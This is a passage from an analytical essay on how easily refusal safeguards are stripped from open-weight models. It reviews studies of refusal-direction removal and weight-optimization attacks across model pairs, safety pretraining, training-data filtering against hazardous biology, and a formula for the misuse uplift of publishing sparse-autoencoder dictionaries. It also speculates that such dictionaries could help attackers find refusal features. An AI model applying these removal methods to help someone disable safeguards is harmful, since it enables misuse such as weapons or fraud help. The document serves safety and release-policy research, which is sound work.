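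The evidence on safety-focused pretraining is mixed. Agnihotri and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained with different parts of the safety recipe. The version trained with the full recipe still refused most harmful requests, while versions without the tags or the refusal conversations lost many of their refusals. The test used only 50 harmful requests. An ordinary Qwen3 model lost no refusals in the same test, although others have removed refusals from Qwen3 models without much trouble, so surviving this procedure doesn't prove much. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found its safety-pretrained model brittle.

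If a developer blocked fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts and removal of the refusal direction on the same model, a sparse autoencoder might help an attacker find features involved in refusal that comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts misses. This is speculation, because none of these studies tested a sparse autoencoder on a hardened model. The autoencoder would also have to fit the hardened model. The developer might not publish one that does, but outsiders could train one for a single layer of a small model in a few hours.

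### Do newer models resist removal better?

Developers might also be making removal harder just by improving their ordinary safety training. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal program, had reported that removing a direction often fails on the latest models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases, using 972 harmful requests that had not been used to alter the models. Young used an automated judge to identify refusals.

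The table shows how much more often the newer model in each pair refused, in percentage points. The last column covers the newer kind of removal, which adjusts the weights by trial and improvement instead of estimating a direction.

| Older → newer model | Before any change | After direction-based removal, average | After the newer kind of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
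| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Resistance rose unevenly. The newer OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, resisted direction-based removal much better than its predecessor, but it refused only 11% of requests after the other method was used. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model refused more requests after either kind of removal, though this may partly reflect its higher initial refusal rate. Results depended so much on the method that testing only one could be badly misleading. Gemma 4 still refused 90% of requests after the simplest direction-based method, but only 0.6% after the newer method.

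Young altered each of the larger models only once with each method, although the outcome depends partly on chance. When he repeated the work on the smallest pair, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25, and the +14.2 in the table's last row fell to zero. Of the changes after removal in the four larger pairs, only the OLMo increase stood out from this noise under both of Young's estimates of it. Even that result is not firm evidence about better safety training, because paired models also differ in architecture and often in size.

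Gemma's small increase under direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The public test sets alone showed a decrease. No human checked the judge's decisions.

The study also limited how long each search for a good alteration could run and how far it could change the model. A typical direction-based search took 18 minutes on one powerful GPU. Hobbyists had done better on some of the same models. One published version of the new Qwen model refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and lost almost no ability. A model that looks resistant in this study may therefore resist only a brief attempt.

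### When the model never learned the subject

Removing refusals gives users access only to what a model already knows. Dombrowski and colleagues score models by multiplying accuracy by compliance. Suppose removing refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95%. For a model that answers 85% of questions about a hazardous subject correctly, the score rises by 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. For a model that can only guess among four options, it rises by 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, all of it from correct guesses. A better removal tool can't supply the missing knowledge, whether it uses a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a refusal direction or fine-tuning on a few dozen examples.

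O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* to see whether a developer could create this kind of ignorance. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total. In another, they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects than a model trained on everything, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

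The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This run took 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing is not the main obstacle to going further. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good training data. Their dataset, a fairly harmless stand-in, and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology would first have to find a large amount of text about it.

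A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Adding a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful material helped, but no model withstood supplied passages combined with fine-tuning. The researchers point out that a person could also find easily searchable information without the model. That is less reassuring if the model is much better than the person at working out how to use the information.

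Later studies suggest that developers can do better than dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they dropped whole documents instead, the equivalent was only about 1/30. The effect of token filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is still very small.

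*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates between training a model on filtered text and training it to get worse at medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone.

Interpretability tools may help with this defence. Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders to label the medical tokens, then trained classifiers that need less compute on those labels, and report that this worked better than supervised methods. So even a sparse autoencoder that is little use for stripping refusals could help a developer build a safeguard that stripping refusals can't undo.

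Filtering training data won't prevent every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to attack. Writing a fraudulent email takes little specialised knowledge, and it is hard to see what a developer could leave out of the training data to make a model bad at hacking but good at programming.

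It isn't clear how many developers filter training data for hazards. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned doing so, but none specified exactly what they had removed or how well it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit content from a new model's training text, and lists filters for individual harms as future work.

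### Does capability change the uplift or only the stakes?

Let $K$ stand for how much a model could help a misuser if it never refused and the alteration did it no damage. If $v$ is the share of that help that a method delivers, the uplift from a published tool is

$$U = K\,\bigl(v_{\text{tool}} - \max(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n)\bigr)$$

Greater capability alone raises the stakes only for people who already benefit from the tool. A more capable model has a larger $K$, but no value of $K$ can turn a negative difference into a positive one. In the invented example used earlier to define uplift, the dictionary stays useless to someone who can fine-tune, however capable the model is. Someone who can only prompt or steer a model on a website does get a small uplift, and the potential harm from that uplift grows in proportion to $K$.

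Larger models may also change how well each method works, mostly in favour of the alternatives to public dictionaries and steering vectors. They need more hardware to fine-tune, which could make steering more attractive to someone with little money. But even Kimi K2.5 was cheap to strip of its safeguards, and one person who does this can share the result. Fine-tuning also worked better on the larger Llama models in Dombrowski and colleagues' study. Dictionaries are rarer for large models. The main public suites stop at models with 35 billion parameters, although Goodfire also released dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 alongside *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025).

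Goodfire argued that its Llama dictionaries were safe because the models were too weak to help with biological weapons. That argument holds only if $K$ is small, which is no longer a safe assumption for the best open models. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use such weapons. OpenAI was similarly cautious about its ChatGPT agent. O'Brien and colleagues also put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap applies to biology, the best open models had caught up with those systems by the summer of 2026.

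That estimate is rough, because both companies were being cautious and had not shown that their models gave such help, and because a gap measured on general benchmarks may be wider or narrower in biology. The case is clearer in cybersecurity, where the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Most public dictionaries describe much smaller models, which may still be too weak to help much with biological weapons, but that argument never applied to fraud.

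A laboratory that publishes a dictionary for a highly capable model would therefore have to argue that the dictionary adds little to what fine-tuning and prompts can already do. That argument holds at any level of capability as long as fine-tuning and prompts remain easy ways to strip safeguards. It would also weaken if a developer successfully hardened the model without filtering its knowledge. The laboratory would then need to test the dictionary on the hardened model before releasing it.
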